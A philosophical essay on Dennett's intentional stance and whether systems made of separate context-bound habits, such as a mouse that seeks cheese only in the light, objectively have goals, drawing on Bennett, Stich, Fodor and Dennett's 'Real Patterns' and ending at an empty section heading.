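# The intentional stance and whether a patchwork system objectively has goals

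## What is being asked when we ask whether a system has a goal

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced it in *Intentional Systems* (1971), with a chess computer as his main example, and over the next twenty years he built a theory of belief and desire on it. According to that theory, a system has a goal when treating it as a rational agent with that goal predicts its behaviour well. Other philosophers think good prediction is at most a symptom of having a goal, and that the goal itself must be a state inside the system that represents some outcome and steers behaviour towards it.

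The disagreement often makes no practical difference. Someone who walks to the kitchen, fills the kettle and takes down a cup wants tea on either account. The two accounts may differ over a system whose behaviour comes from separate habits, each active in its own circumstances and none controlling the others. A brain or an artificial neural network might be such a system.

In this section, a goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about, given what it believes. A mouse that runs to an empty corner where it found cheese yesterday still has cheese as its goal, because it believes the cheese is there. This definition leaves out feelings, as does the action-based theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held. On that theory, if Nora desires tea, that is because she is disposed to get herself some, and her warm thoughts about tea merely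 accompany the desire. Read strictly, the theory leans toward Dennett's view, since almost any mechanism could underlie a disposition to fetch tea. His opponents can accept the link between desire and action but add a condition about what produces the action.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose someone playing against a chess computer wants to know its next move. Dennett pointed out in 1971 that the player could, in principle, work it out from physics, by tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until a piece of type struck the paper and printed the reply. He called this the physical stance. Doing this for a computer would take an absurd amount of work, and people mostly rely on physics when something has broken. For example, they can predict that a machine full of flood water will not print a move, whatever its program.

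A player who has a copy of the program can instead take the design stance, which means ignoring what the machine is made of, assuming it works as designed, and following the program's instructions by hand to work out its reply. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) uses the easier case of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from a glance at the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction is worthless, and only the physical stance can predict what the clock will do.

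By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent can instead take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move and expecting the computer to make it. If taking a knight would lead to the loss of a rook, the computer will probably leave the knight alone. Dennett uses "rational" in a thin sense here, to mean optimally designed relative to a set of goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), under certain constraints (the rules, the position on the board) and with whatever information the system has. The stance seldom singles out one move, but Dennett estimated in *Real Patterns* (1991) that it can usually eliminate about ninety per cent of the legal ones, which is a great deal for so little work.

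The intentional stance is convenient, but it requires more assumptions than the design stance. Predictions from either stance fail if the machine malfunctions, but an intentional prediction also fails if the machine works perfectly and its programmer made a mistake.

The general strategy, for things other than chess computers, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want. Then one predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downwards when the system falls short. In the definition Dennett settled on, an intentional system is one for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions of behaviour. He did not specify how reliable the predictions must be, which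 matters a good deal for a system that fits its supposed goal only some of the time.

### A mouse that goes to the cheese only in the light

In a 1971 paper, Dennett describes a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go by assuming it has a couple of beliefs (cat to the left, cheese to the right) and a couple of desires (to eat, to avoid the cat), without knowing anything about its training.

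Now take a less obliging mouse. It stands where a maze forks into two arms. One arm holds cheese, the left as often as the right, and half of the trials take place in the dark. With the light on, the mouse always goes to the cheese. In the dark it always turns left. That makes four kinds of trial, all equally common:

| Lighting | Cheese is on the | Mouse turns | Reaches the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
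| Light | left | left | yes |
| Light | right | right | yes |
| Dark | left | left | yes |
| Dark | right | left | no |

Does it want cheese? It gets there on three trials out of four, but one of the three looks like luck.

Several attributions fit the table. The mouse may always want cheese but be unable to tell in the dark where it is. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, turning left is as good as turning right, so a perfectly rational cheese-seeker might turn left. Or the mouse may want cheese in the light and the left side in the dark, which amounts to a single goal whose content changes with the situation (a context-indexed goal). Or it may want nothing and have two habits, one of which happens to look like wanting.

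The four rows don't decide between these candidate explanations, but further trials could narrow them down. Suppose the mouse had learned that a bell always rings from the arm with the cheese. If it wanted the cheese and just didn't know where it was in the dark, it should follow the bell. Under the other explanations, it should keep turning left. The bell would not distinguish a desire for the left side from a habit of turning left, but blocking the direct way into the left arm might, since a mouse that wanted to be there would presumably look for another way in.

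Some terms from the study of decision-making help to describe the mouse without prejudging the answer. A policy is a rule or disposition that maps situations to actions. Writing *c* for the side on which the cheese lies, the mouse's policy π is:

π(light, *c*) = *c*

π(dark, *c*) = left

A thermostat has a policy in this sense, and so does a vending machine, so having one implies nothing about goals.

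A context-bound policy operates only in certain situations and takes no account of what other policies do elsewhere. Suppose that each line of the formula describes a separate mechanism in the mouse, one active in the light and one in the dark. The left arm begins to give electric shocks, and the mouse discovers this with the light on. The light mechanism changes so that the mouse avoids the left arm, but the dark mechanism stays the same, so the mouse still turns left in the dark and gets shocked. A patchwork system's behaviour comes from many context-bound policies with no single controller above them, and this mouse would be about the smallest example. The lighting determines which mechanism is active, so nothing inside the mouse has to choose between them.

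We cannot tell from π whether the mouse is a patchwork. One can write any consistent behaviour as a single policy by listing what the system does in each situation, and a unified cheese-seeker that cannot find cheese in the dark has exactly the same π as a pair of unconnected mechanisms. "Patchwork" describes how the behaviour comes about, which makes the question harder to settle from behaviour alone. The shock in the left arm is worth considering because the two designs would handle it differently.

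### What "objective" could mean

People who ask whether the mouse *really* wants cheese usually want to know whether the answer is objective, but "objective" can mean quite different things.

Asking whether a system has a goal can mean asking whether attributing the goal to it successfully predicts its behaviour, which does not depend on the observer. Someone who bets that the animal will go to the cheese in every lit trial will win every bet, and even an observer who dislikes talk of animal desires will see that the bets were won. In 1971 Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of somebody trying to explain and predict it, which seems to imply that a computer could have goals for a novice and lack them for an engineer. Ten years later he conceded that his presentation had sometimes suggested this reading, and he rejected it. He said that whether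 to adopt the stance is a free decision, but how well it would work is a matter of fact.

Objectivity can also mean that only one attribution fits. Success does not guarantee this. Dennett allows that two rival interpretations of the same person may be about equally good and better than any others, and says this would itself be a fact about the person. He thought the possibility practically negligible for creatures as complex as humans. It is much more significant for a mouse with four rows of data, as the competing accounts of its left turns show. When rival attributions fit equally well and no further fact decides between them, philosophers call this indeterminacy. The description of the mouse does not establish indeterminacy, because further facts (the bell, the blocked arm) might still decide between the accounts.

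Finally, we may be asking whether something inside the system corresponds to what we attribute to it. Dennett compares this conception with the question whether somebody has a virus. An observer may guess the answer from outward signs, perhaps very reliably, but the guess is right or wrong because of what is in the body. For the mouse to have the goal in this sense, some state inside it must stand for the cheese and help turn the animal towards it. Such a state can exist without predictive success, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) mentions a recently paralysed person, who presumably still has beliefs although almost no behaviour is left to predict. And a mouse could in principle run to the cheese every time by a reflex in which nothing stands for cheese.

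### Two kinds of realism

Mild realism, Dennett's own position, holds that beliefs and goals are real patterns in a system's behavior. On this view, it is true that a system has a certain belief or goal if the interpretation that best predicts its behavior includes that belief or goal, whether or not anything inside the system corresponds to it.

Representational realism holds that a system has a goal only if some state inside it represents that goal and guides its behaviour because it represents the goal. On this view, successful prediction is evidence that the system has the goal, but it is not what makes that true.

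The best-known defender of the second view was the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Dennett's *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) summarizes Fodor's view as holding that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". Determinate content is a strong condition, because an inner state that definitely represents cheese, as opposed to food or the left-hand smell, settles which of several equally predictive attributions is true. On Fodor's view, then, a true attribution corresponds to an inner state, and the determinate content of that state makes the attribution uniquely correct. A less strict representational realist could require the inner state but allow its exact content to be somewhat vague.

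The two camps agree that everyday talk about beliefs and desires is objectively successful at predicting behaviour. Dennett observes that Fodor accepts this, as does Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to do away with such talk. Mild realism also does not deny that brains contain representations. In 1981 Dennett even thought that some version of Fodor's hypothesis of a language of thought, an inner code with a sentence-like structure, would prove correct if given plenty of latitude. But he considered this a further claim about the world, since one can accept that there is a pattern in a person's behaviour and still doubt that a matching structure exists in the brain. The two camps disagree about whether having a goal depends on that structure.

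Dennett is in the minority here, at least about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of the representational picture. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), whose author favours a rival view, also calls representationalism probably the dominant model. The dissent is long-standing, though. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) argued that we lack sufficient reason to believe in inner states that cause actions in the way strong realists require, or even to think that folk psychology is committed to them.

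Patchwork systems raise problems for both views. A mild realist has to say how much misprediction is compatible with having a goal, and whether "cheese in the light, the left side in the dark" is a goal or only restates the table in terms of wants. A representational realist who examined the mouse's insides might find a representation of cheese in the light mechanism and none in the dark one. It would then be unclear whether the mouse wants cheese, a part of it does, or the mouse wants cheese only while the light is on.

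### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Thought experiments and philosophical arguments can help us decide what the word "goal" should require, but they can't tell us what is inside any actual mouse. They can show that a view has implications its defenders would rather not accept, and they can separate features that occur together in ordinary cases.

Whether a system's behavior fits only one account of its goals is partly a mathematical question. It depends on how many combinations of goals, beliefs and degrees of rationality would produce exactly what the system does in every situation. If many would, observing more behavior will not help, and choosing one requires an assumption or another kind of evidence.

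Predictive gain measures the objective success of a description by how much better it predicts behaviour than chance does, in bits per choice. It can show how much worse the simple attribution "wants cheese" predicts than the context-indexed one, and whether the difference is large. Researchers must still decide how much predictive gain is needed for a system to count as having the goal.

Experiments on animals and people can provide some evidence of the inner counterpart by changing the goal's value. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter makes a reward unattractive, for example by pairing the cheese with illness outside the maze, and then tests whether the mouse still runs to the arm that holds it. If the mouse runs there less before it could have learned from bad cheese in the maze, something in the animal must connect the action with the current value of its outcome. If it runs as eagerly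 as before, its behavior looks more like habit, even if "wants cheese" had predicted it well until then. Brain recordings can add evidence about where the connection between action and outcome value lies.

Researchers can inspect trained networks more closely, because they can read every internal value, change one, and rerun the same trial with everything else unchanged. The representational realist needs more than a reading of the values, because a network might carry a legible trace of where the cheese is without using it to choose a direction. To test whether the network uses the trace, a researcher can change it to "right" while the cheese stays on the left, and see which way the network turns.

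## Thought experiments for the view that goals are what prediction finds

Dennett made much of his case for mild realism in *True Believers*, largely through imagined situations. He claims there that belief is objective, and also that an observer can detect a belief only by taking the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance predicts. Many people think these claims are incompatible. Dennett writes mostly about belief, but the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires together, so his argument also covers goals.

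### The method, step by step

An observer who has assumed that a system is rational first attributes beliefs to it. Dennett's rule is to credit the system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who watched a gun being loaded knows it is loaded, and we would need an outlandish story to accept that he didn't. He probably doesn't know the ratio of spectacles to trousers in the room, although he could have counted, because he has no interest in it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake.

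Dennett next attributes desires. For people, he starts with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain, then adds whatever they believe is the best way to get these. Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. He then predicts behavior from the beliefs and desires together.

With enough freedom, an observer could make almost any behaviour look rational by pairing odd beliefs with odd desires. The word "ought" is supposed to prevent this by tying the beliefs to what the agent has been exposed to and the desires to what it needs. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett doubted that this was enough. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he counted only two rules in Dennett's writing on animals, and he considered both extremely mild: assume that the animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants, and don't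 attribute more of a mind than the facts require. Dennett replied in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993) that these constraints were "not mild at all" and already contained the discipline Bennett wanted.

Predictions from the intentional stance are usually coarse. We can't use it to predict the exact trades a stockbroker will make, but we may be able to predict that he won't buy utilities today. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone can predict dozens of consequences. For example, the president will confer with the cabinet and dismiss the secretary, journalists will report it, and readers of the editorials will write letters.

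Dennett also applies the method far beyond people. He says that a clam that believes danger is near will keep its shell shut until it is convinced the danger has passed. Where spring storms come late, he recommends planting apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that it is spring. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into a second-best path, and used this idea to protect a water pump. Dennett admits that the list mixes serious attributions with figures of speech. He declines to sort the real believers from the rest, because he thinks the job would be endless or the result arbitrary. But the term "intentional system" means something only if some things fall outside it.

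### The lectern

Dennett's test case is the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If successful prediction is enough for something to have a goal, then the lectern and every rock have goals.

Dennett excludes the lectern because the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what it will do. We already knew it would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, the stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

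Taken literally, this view makes having a goal depend on what the observer already knew, which Dennett did not want. An engineer who understands a thermostat gains nothing by supposing that it wants the room warmer, while the householder may gain a good deal. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) pointed out that what people know about a thermostat is often best expressed in terms of beliefs and goals, even though the repairman works from the design and physical stances. That gives the householder a good reason to talk this way, but the reason depends partly on what the householder knows.

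A better reason to exclude the lectern doesn't depend on anyone's prior knowledge. The description "it stays where it is unless something moves it" predicts everything that the supposed desire predicts, and assumes much less. Suppose someone pushes the lectern into a corner, where it stays. Someone who thinks it has desires can say that it now believes the corner is the centre of the world, or that it wants to go back but can't move, but they can choose between these explanations only after seeing what it does. The test is therefore whether the goal attribution predicts something that a simpler description of the same behaviour would miss.

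The mouse's context-indexed goal has to pass this test too. If we write down "cheese in the light, the left side in the dark" after watching all four kinds of trial, we have done roughly what Dennett did with the lectern. The attribution begins to be useful if it predicts something new, such as what the mouse does when we block the left arm.

### What a goal has to unite

Bennett proposed a similar rule, the unity condition, which allows talk of thoughts and wants only when it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a water animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical. Because one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, saying "it wants food" adds nothing. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills, prompted sometimes by a smell and sometimes by a sound. No single description of the stimuli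 or muscle movements covers these episodes, but in each one the animal could get food by doing something, and did it. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also counts situations that merely resemble, to the animal's senses, ones in which it could get food.

Bennett's condition for having a goal comes in degrees. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he considers a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue. This looks like pursuing a goal until we suppose that a single mechanism links the fly's nearness to the tongue's movement. His condition rules out a goal when one mechanism accounts for the whole pattern, and supports one when thousands of different mechanisms serve the same end. Many cases fall in between.

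On Bennett's account, a patchwork system's many separate mechanisms count in favour of its having a goal, provided that their effects converge on the same outcome. The mouse doesn't meet this condition because its two mechanisms lead to different places, one to the cheese and the other to the left arm.

Bennett also asks why we should expect an animal that has run, swum and climbed for food to dig for it when it needs to. Its mechanisms might all have produced food by coincidence, in which case we could not use the pattern to predict what the animal will do in a new situation. He suggests that it could be more than a coincidence if evolution preserved the mechanisms because they fed the animal's ancestors, or if the animal learns from experience which movements bring food.

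Dennett accepted both suggestions but doubted that the unity condition separates real goals from apparent ones. He replied that what one theorist calls a unifying concept, another will call inflated shorthand for a list of tropisms, meaning automatic responses to stimuli. He thought that nothing, human beings included, is a perfect intentional system, just as no bearing is free of friction, and that there are only better and worse approximations. He may be right that there is no sharp line, but the two descriptions still lead to different predictions. We can use "it wants food" to make a prediction about digging, which we can't do with a list of the tropisms seen so far.

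### Martians who predict us by physics alone

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the most extreme form of the problem of the observer's knowledge. Suppose Martians arrive who are as far beyond us as clever engineers are beyond simple thermostats. They see Wall Street as a swarm of particles and can calculate the closing Dow Jones average days in advance without treating anyone as having beliefs. The intentional stance would give them no prediction they couldn't already make. This raises the question of whether, to them, we are no more believers than the lectern is to us.

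Dennett answers with a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have moved his fingers in countless other ways, or somebody else could have placed the order, without changing what the market did next. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern. Dennett compares him to someone who doesn't realize that different devices could serve as the spark plug in an engine. The Martian could calculate the consequences of each alternative order and get the same result every time, but unless he noticed what the orders had in common, he would be left with a long list of apparent coincidences.

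In a second story, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen next. They hear Mrs Gardner take a call from her husband, who is bringing his boss home within the hour. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to work out, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. To him the Earthling's success looks like magic. The story is meant to show that the pattern is robust as well as real, since Mr Gardner will probably turn up with the wine despite any small physical disturbances on the way.

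Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story, which is that a Martian who competes with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as something with beliefs and a desire to win. A member of his audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also include the Earthling in his physical calculations and work out the prediction before hearing it. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would watch the words come out as if on a Ouija board and still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information had produced a true sentence.

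*The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology* (McGregor and Chrisley, 2020) reproduces the Martian's bafflement with an object that has no mind. An Earthling looks at a rugged slope, sees nothing that a rolling rock could catch on, and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. A Martian who can only calculate forwards, bounce by bounce, should find this prediction just as miraculous, yet nobody thinks that the rock wants to reach the bottom. So the Martian's surprise shows that particle-by-particle prediction misses some patterns, but not that the pattern in Mr Gardner's behaviour is one of beliefs and goals.

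### A physicist with no idea of minds

McGregor and Chrisley imagine an "ultra-scientist" who understands physics but has no notion of a mind, and give her an unfamiliar blob one centimetre across. In each trial, a ball rolls down a rugged surface and drops through one of two chutes, ten centimetres apart, within five seconds. In over ninety per cent of trials, the blob is directly under the chute the ball drops through within the same five seconds, and it never moves faster than a certain speed.

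The scientist wants to predict where the blob will be after three seconds. She knows nothing about its mechanism, but she knows where it starts, where it will probably finish and how fast it can go. If it has to be under the left-hand chute two seconds later, it must already be on the left-hand side. McGregor and Chrisley call this temporal interpolation, because she infers what happens in between from the beginning and the expected end. She can attribute something like a goal to the blob this way, but nothing like a belief. McGregor and Chrisley point out that some effect like magnetism might simply draw the blob to the ball.

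She then repeats the experiment with the surface inside a lead-lined box, which closes soon after the ball is released. Once the box is shut, she applies a magnetic field inside it that diverts the ball to the other chute. As far as she can tell, no effect of the field can reach the blob, so the blob should move as it would have without the field and head for the wrong chute. McGregor and Chrisley stipulate that it goes there.

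The general principle applies when a typical environment and an unusual one affect an object in exactly the same way for a while. If the object's behaviour leads to a certain outcome in the typical environment, we should expect the same behaviour in the unusual one, even when it prevents that outcome there. If we call the typical environment the object's belief and the outcome its goal, we get the everyday rule that an agent does what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true.

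This goes further than the story of the wine, because it identifies a behavioural difference between the blob and the rock. The blob goes wrong systematically, and the scientist can predict its error by working out what would have succeeded in a world slightly different from ours. But the argument still depends partly on the observer, because it requires that reasoning back from the outcome be the most practical way to predict the behaviour. That is why the surface is rugged. If a ball released to the left always came out on the left, the scientist could predict the blob from the release alone and wouldn't need anything like a goal.

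The blob's success rate and its mistake are also stipulations. They show what evidence would call for attributing a goal, but we can learn only from experiments whether a given animal or machine provides that evidence. McGregor and Chrisley deliberately take no position on whether the blob itself has beliefs or goals.

### A thermostat that could do no other job

Dennett uses a thermostat to argue that defining belief by prediction still takes the inside of the system into account. We might playfully grant an ordinary thermostat half a dozen beliefs, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to different equipment, so the most we can say is that it believes *something* is too high or too low.

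Now suppose we give the device an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that if it is in Winnipeg in December, it is probably somewhere cold. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With every addition, there are fewer other jobs the device could do without being reorganised. Eventually only one interpretation of its states fits in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett, borrowing from McCarthy, compares this to deciphering a coded message. The longer the message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense of it.

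So a system that the intentional stance predicts richly must have complex inner workings, and Dennett is willing to call some of its states representations. But he reverses the order of explanation that representational realists prefer. In his view, an inner state is a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of an intentional system. He also thinks there is no point between the simple thermostat and a person at which real representation suddenly begins.

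The argument depends on the additions working together. Dennett's device can use its information about geography when it estimates the temperature, and use that estimate when it buys fuel. If we put ten sensors in a box and wired each to its own switch, we would have ten simple thermostats, and we could give any of them another job without affecting the rest. A patchwork system might be like this, with many parts but hardly any constraint on what each one is about.

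McCarthy thought Dennett was asking for too much structure. He suspected that it is reasonable to attribute much more partial sets of beliefs and goals, and he wasn't convinced that attributing beliefs always requires attributing goals. He wrote that setting a high standard to persuade sceptics was like starting the number system at 2 to convince people that numbers make sense. On that scale, he placed the thermostat at 1, or perhaps 2.

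### A pattern in behaviour and a pattern in the brain

Dennett ends by warning against confusing the pattern in behaviour, which the Martians missed, with a matching pattern in the brain. He thinks experience has confirmed the pattern in behaviour beyond doubt. A matching pattern in the brain would mean an inner state for each belief, with parts corresponding to the words we use to express it. He thinks there are reasons to believe in this second pattern too, but not overwhelming ones.

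Dennett's main reason for taking the language of thought seriously comes from engineering. Adding ten per cent more inputs to a system, or ten per cent more words for it to recognise, tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain copes, presumably by using a compact and extendable system of representation, and language is our only model of one. Dennett sums this up as "what else could it be?" This makes the language of thought worth investigating but does not establish it.

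*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), an essay that first appeared thirty years earlier, retells Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes copy those of a woman called Mary as closely as you like. Sally runs a different program that produces the same actions, apart from details such as delays and errors. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well, although only Ruth works the way Mary does. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (Egan 1995) likewise defends a "minimalist" reading of everyday psychology that could survive even the most radical developments in cognitive science.

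We can't learn from the robots whether human brains contain a matching pattern. Dennett's confidence about behaviour rests on how well people predict one another every day, rather than on the Martians or robots. We can infer little from that success about a mouse or a network until someone has tried to predict its behaviour using the intentional stance.

### Are people rational enough?

Stich's main complaint is that people are not as rational as the intentional stance requires. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first look for something the person didn't know or for priorities we had misjudged, and only later question his rationality. Stich says this is wrong. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we assume he is not yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents.

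Desires cause the same trouble. Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he sees a bar at the checkout and eats it anyway. Brown dislikes hot weather but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. It is hard to see in what sense Brown *ought* to want the spider, yet he plainly wants it.

Stich finds two possible defences in Dennett's writings. The hard line keeps the ideal of rationality and plays down the exceptions, partly by arguing that evolution favours creatures whose beliefs are mostly true. Stich replies that evolution favours useful beliefs, even if they are false. An animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poisonous will hold many false beliefs, but may live longer as a result. Dennett could define "rational" as whatever evolution favours, but then an observer would need to study the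 animal's physiology, surroundings and history before predicting anything, which is the work the stance was meant to spare us.

On the soft line, a predictor can model a person as an imperfect agent, choosing whichever limits on memory or reasoning give the best predictions. Dennett was wary of this at first. He compared permitting a level of error in a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that allows up to *k* illegal moves per game. He later granted that everyday prediction relies on many generalisations about how people actually think, but insisted that these are laid over a framework of rationality.

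In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), his direct reply to Stich, Dennett used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, one that no existing theory fully captures. He denied that being rational requires believing everything that follows from one's beliefs, or never holding inconsistent ones. He added that when somebody makes a slip, there may be no exact fact about what that person believed at the time. This allows the boy to count as a believer, but it makes the method vaguer. Stich asks whether a frog, when an insect flies past, ought to believe that there is an insect, that there is food, or only that flicking its tongue will put something tasty in its mouth, and a general term of approval doesn't help much in choosing among these.

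The soft line, which allows for imperfect rationality, looks like the better defence for finding goals. Dennett's definition requires many reliable predictions, and we can still make these about a person who makes mistakes. But an observer who is free to choose the imperfections can fit any behaviour, and attributing goals then becomes as empty as attributing them to the lectern. We could describe the mouse as a cheese-seeker whose reasoning fails in the dark, but this helps only if the same failing predicts what it will do in other dark places.

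Stich would drop the ideal. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves, so we readily attribute beliefs to someone who makes familiar mistakes but hesitate when the mistakes are very strange. He also holds that beliefs are inner states that help cause behaviour, and he draws on Dennett's concession that discovering some "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians would upset our view of them as believers. The puppets would be as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else. If we would still deny that they have beliefs and goals of their own, Stich argues, our ordinary notion of belief must involve more than prediction.

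A mild realist could answer that the pattern in the puppets' behaviour is still there but belongs to a larger system that includes the Martians, as cutting the radio link would show. On this reading, the example shows that successful prediction can leave open which system has the goal, and that finding out may require looking at what controls what. It doesn't prove that a goal must be represented anywhere.

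## The argument that a predictive pattern is real

Dennett's Martians can calculate everything and still miss the pattern in what people do. That answer to Nozick works only if the pattern is real, and *True Believers* doesn't explain what makes a pattern real. Dennett gave an explanation ten years later in *Real Patterns*.

Dennett had often compared beliefs to centres of gravity. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and Fred Dretske that they are perfectly real. Dennett replied that a centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and that we can define other points just as precisely, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. If centres of gravity exist, so does this point, but nobody will ever need it. He therefore put aside the question of whether abstract objects exist and asked why we take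 some of them seriously. He argued only that beliefs might be real in the same way as useful abstractions, since a parallel view is demonstrably right about some simpler things.

### Nine hundred dots

Dennett's simplest examples are six small pictures, which he calls frames. A program prints each one as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to make five black bars, and adds random errors, or noise. Frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, frame D has almost none, and frame F has so much that nobody can see any bars.

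Suppose we want to send a frame to somebody who can't see it. We could go through the dots in order and report whether each is black or white. This takes one bit (the answer to a single yes-or-no question) per dot, so 900 bits. Dennett calls this list the bit map, and it works for any frame, with or without a pattern. We could describe frame D much more briefly by describing the bars and then listing the few dots that don't fit. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a random frame as one that has no description shorter than its bit map. Conversely, Dennett says that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

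The saving depends on the noise. Suppose the program flips each dot with probability *p*, independently of the others. On average, describing the exceptions then takes at least 900 × H(*p*) bits, where

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

is the average information we gain by learning whether a given dot is an exception. If exceptions are rare, we could nearly always have guessed the answer, so we gain very little.

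| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before stating the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

These figures assume an efficient code. It takes almost ten bits to name one dot out of 900, so naming the exceptions one by one, as Dennett does for frame D, would save almost nothing at 10 per cent noise and would take more than twice as many bits as the bit map at 25 per cent. A better code for a noisy frame divides the dots into blocks and gives the shortest codewords to the most common combinations.

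We also have to state the pattern, and if that takes 50 bits, our description of a frame with 33 per cent noise is still 27 bits shorter than the bit map, but at 40 per cent noise it is 24 bits longer. In a frame ten times as large, the description would be shorter than the bit map even at 40 per cent noise. So a faint pattern can count as real in a large body of data but not in a small sample of it. Dennett treats each frame as a window on a much larger world of data, and a few days spent watching an animal likewise give only a small sample of its behaviour.

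Dennett argues that we can't shorten the message by naming a frame "F" and sending only the letter, because the receiver needs a system that works for every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so a typical name would be as long as the bit map.

Patterns of this kind come in degrees. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six increasingly noisy images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, each 65 kilobytes uncompressed. Compression reduces the cleanest to 1 kilobyte and the next four to 19, 30, 46 and 58, but leaves the noisiest at 65.

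Patterns can also be real without being obvious. If we cut frame B into groups of four dots and wrote each group as a single symbol, we would struggle to tell the result from a random series. Expert chess players can remember a position from a real game at a glance, but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. Beginners find both kinds of position equally hard to remember.

Frame F is an awkward case for Dennett, who says that a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognise. The program's "random" noise comes from a short routine that always produces the same series from the same starting value, so somebody who knew both might be able to reproduce frame F from fewer than 900 bits. Frame F would then contain a real pattern by Dennett's criterion, even though nobody who looked at it could ever find or use that pattern.

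### Jones and Brown bet on the same data

Dennett next imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones expects a simple pattern and allows for many errors when he chooses his odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for an error rate of only 5 per cent. Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies, "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke." He points out that he is getting just as rich as Brown by making more bets, and that Brown has to work much harder for each prediction.

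Dennett thinks both patterns are real. Whether to prefer the simple or the accurate one depends on how serious errors would be and how much time and effort the predictor can spare. Evolution and culture have settled many of these choices for us, for example in the design of our sense organs. Scientists make similar choices when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, or treat traders in a market as perfectly rational.

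We can apply this to the mouse that goes to the cheese in the light and turns left in the dark. Suppose we have watched 400 trials and already know the lighting and the position of the cheese in each. Listing the turns takes 400 bits. If Jones says that the mouse goes to the cheese, he is wrong 100 times, and correcting him takes about 325 bits. If he notices that all his mistakes happen in the dark, the corrections take only one bit for each of the 200 dark trials. Brown says that the mouse goes to the cheese in the light and to the left in the dark, and he needs no corrections. As long as the descriptions themselves are short enough, they all save bits, so they all describe real patterns.

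But Brown could have said that the mouse *turns* towards the cheese in the light and left in the dark, without mentioning what it wants. That description is just as short and accurate. The compression criterion therefore shows that there is a pattern in the turns, but not that it is a pattern of goals. To show that it is a pattern of goals, Brown would have to use the mouse's wants to predict something that the rule about turning doesn't, which is the test the lectern failed.

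### A chess computer made of dots

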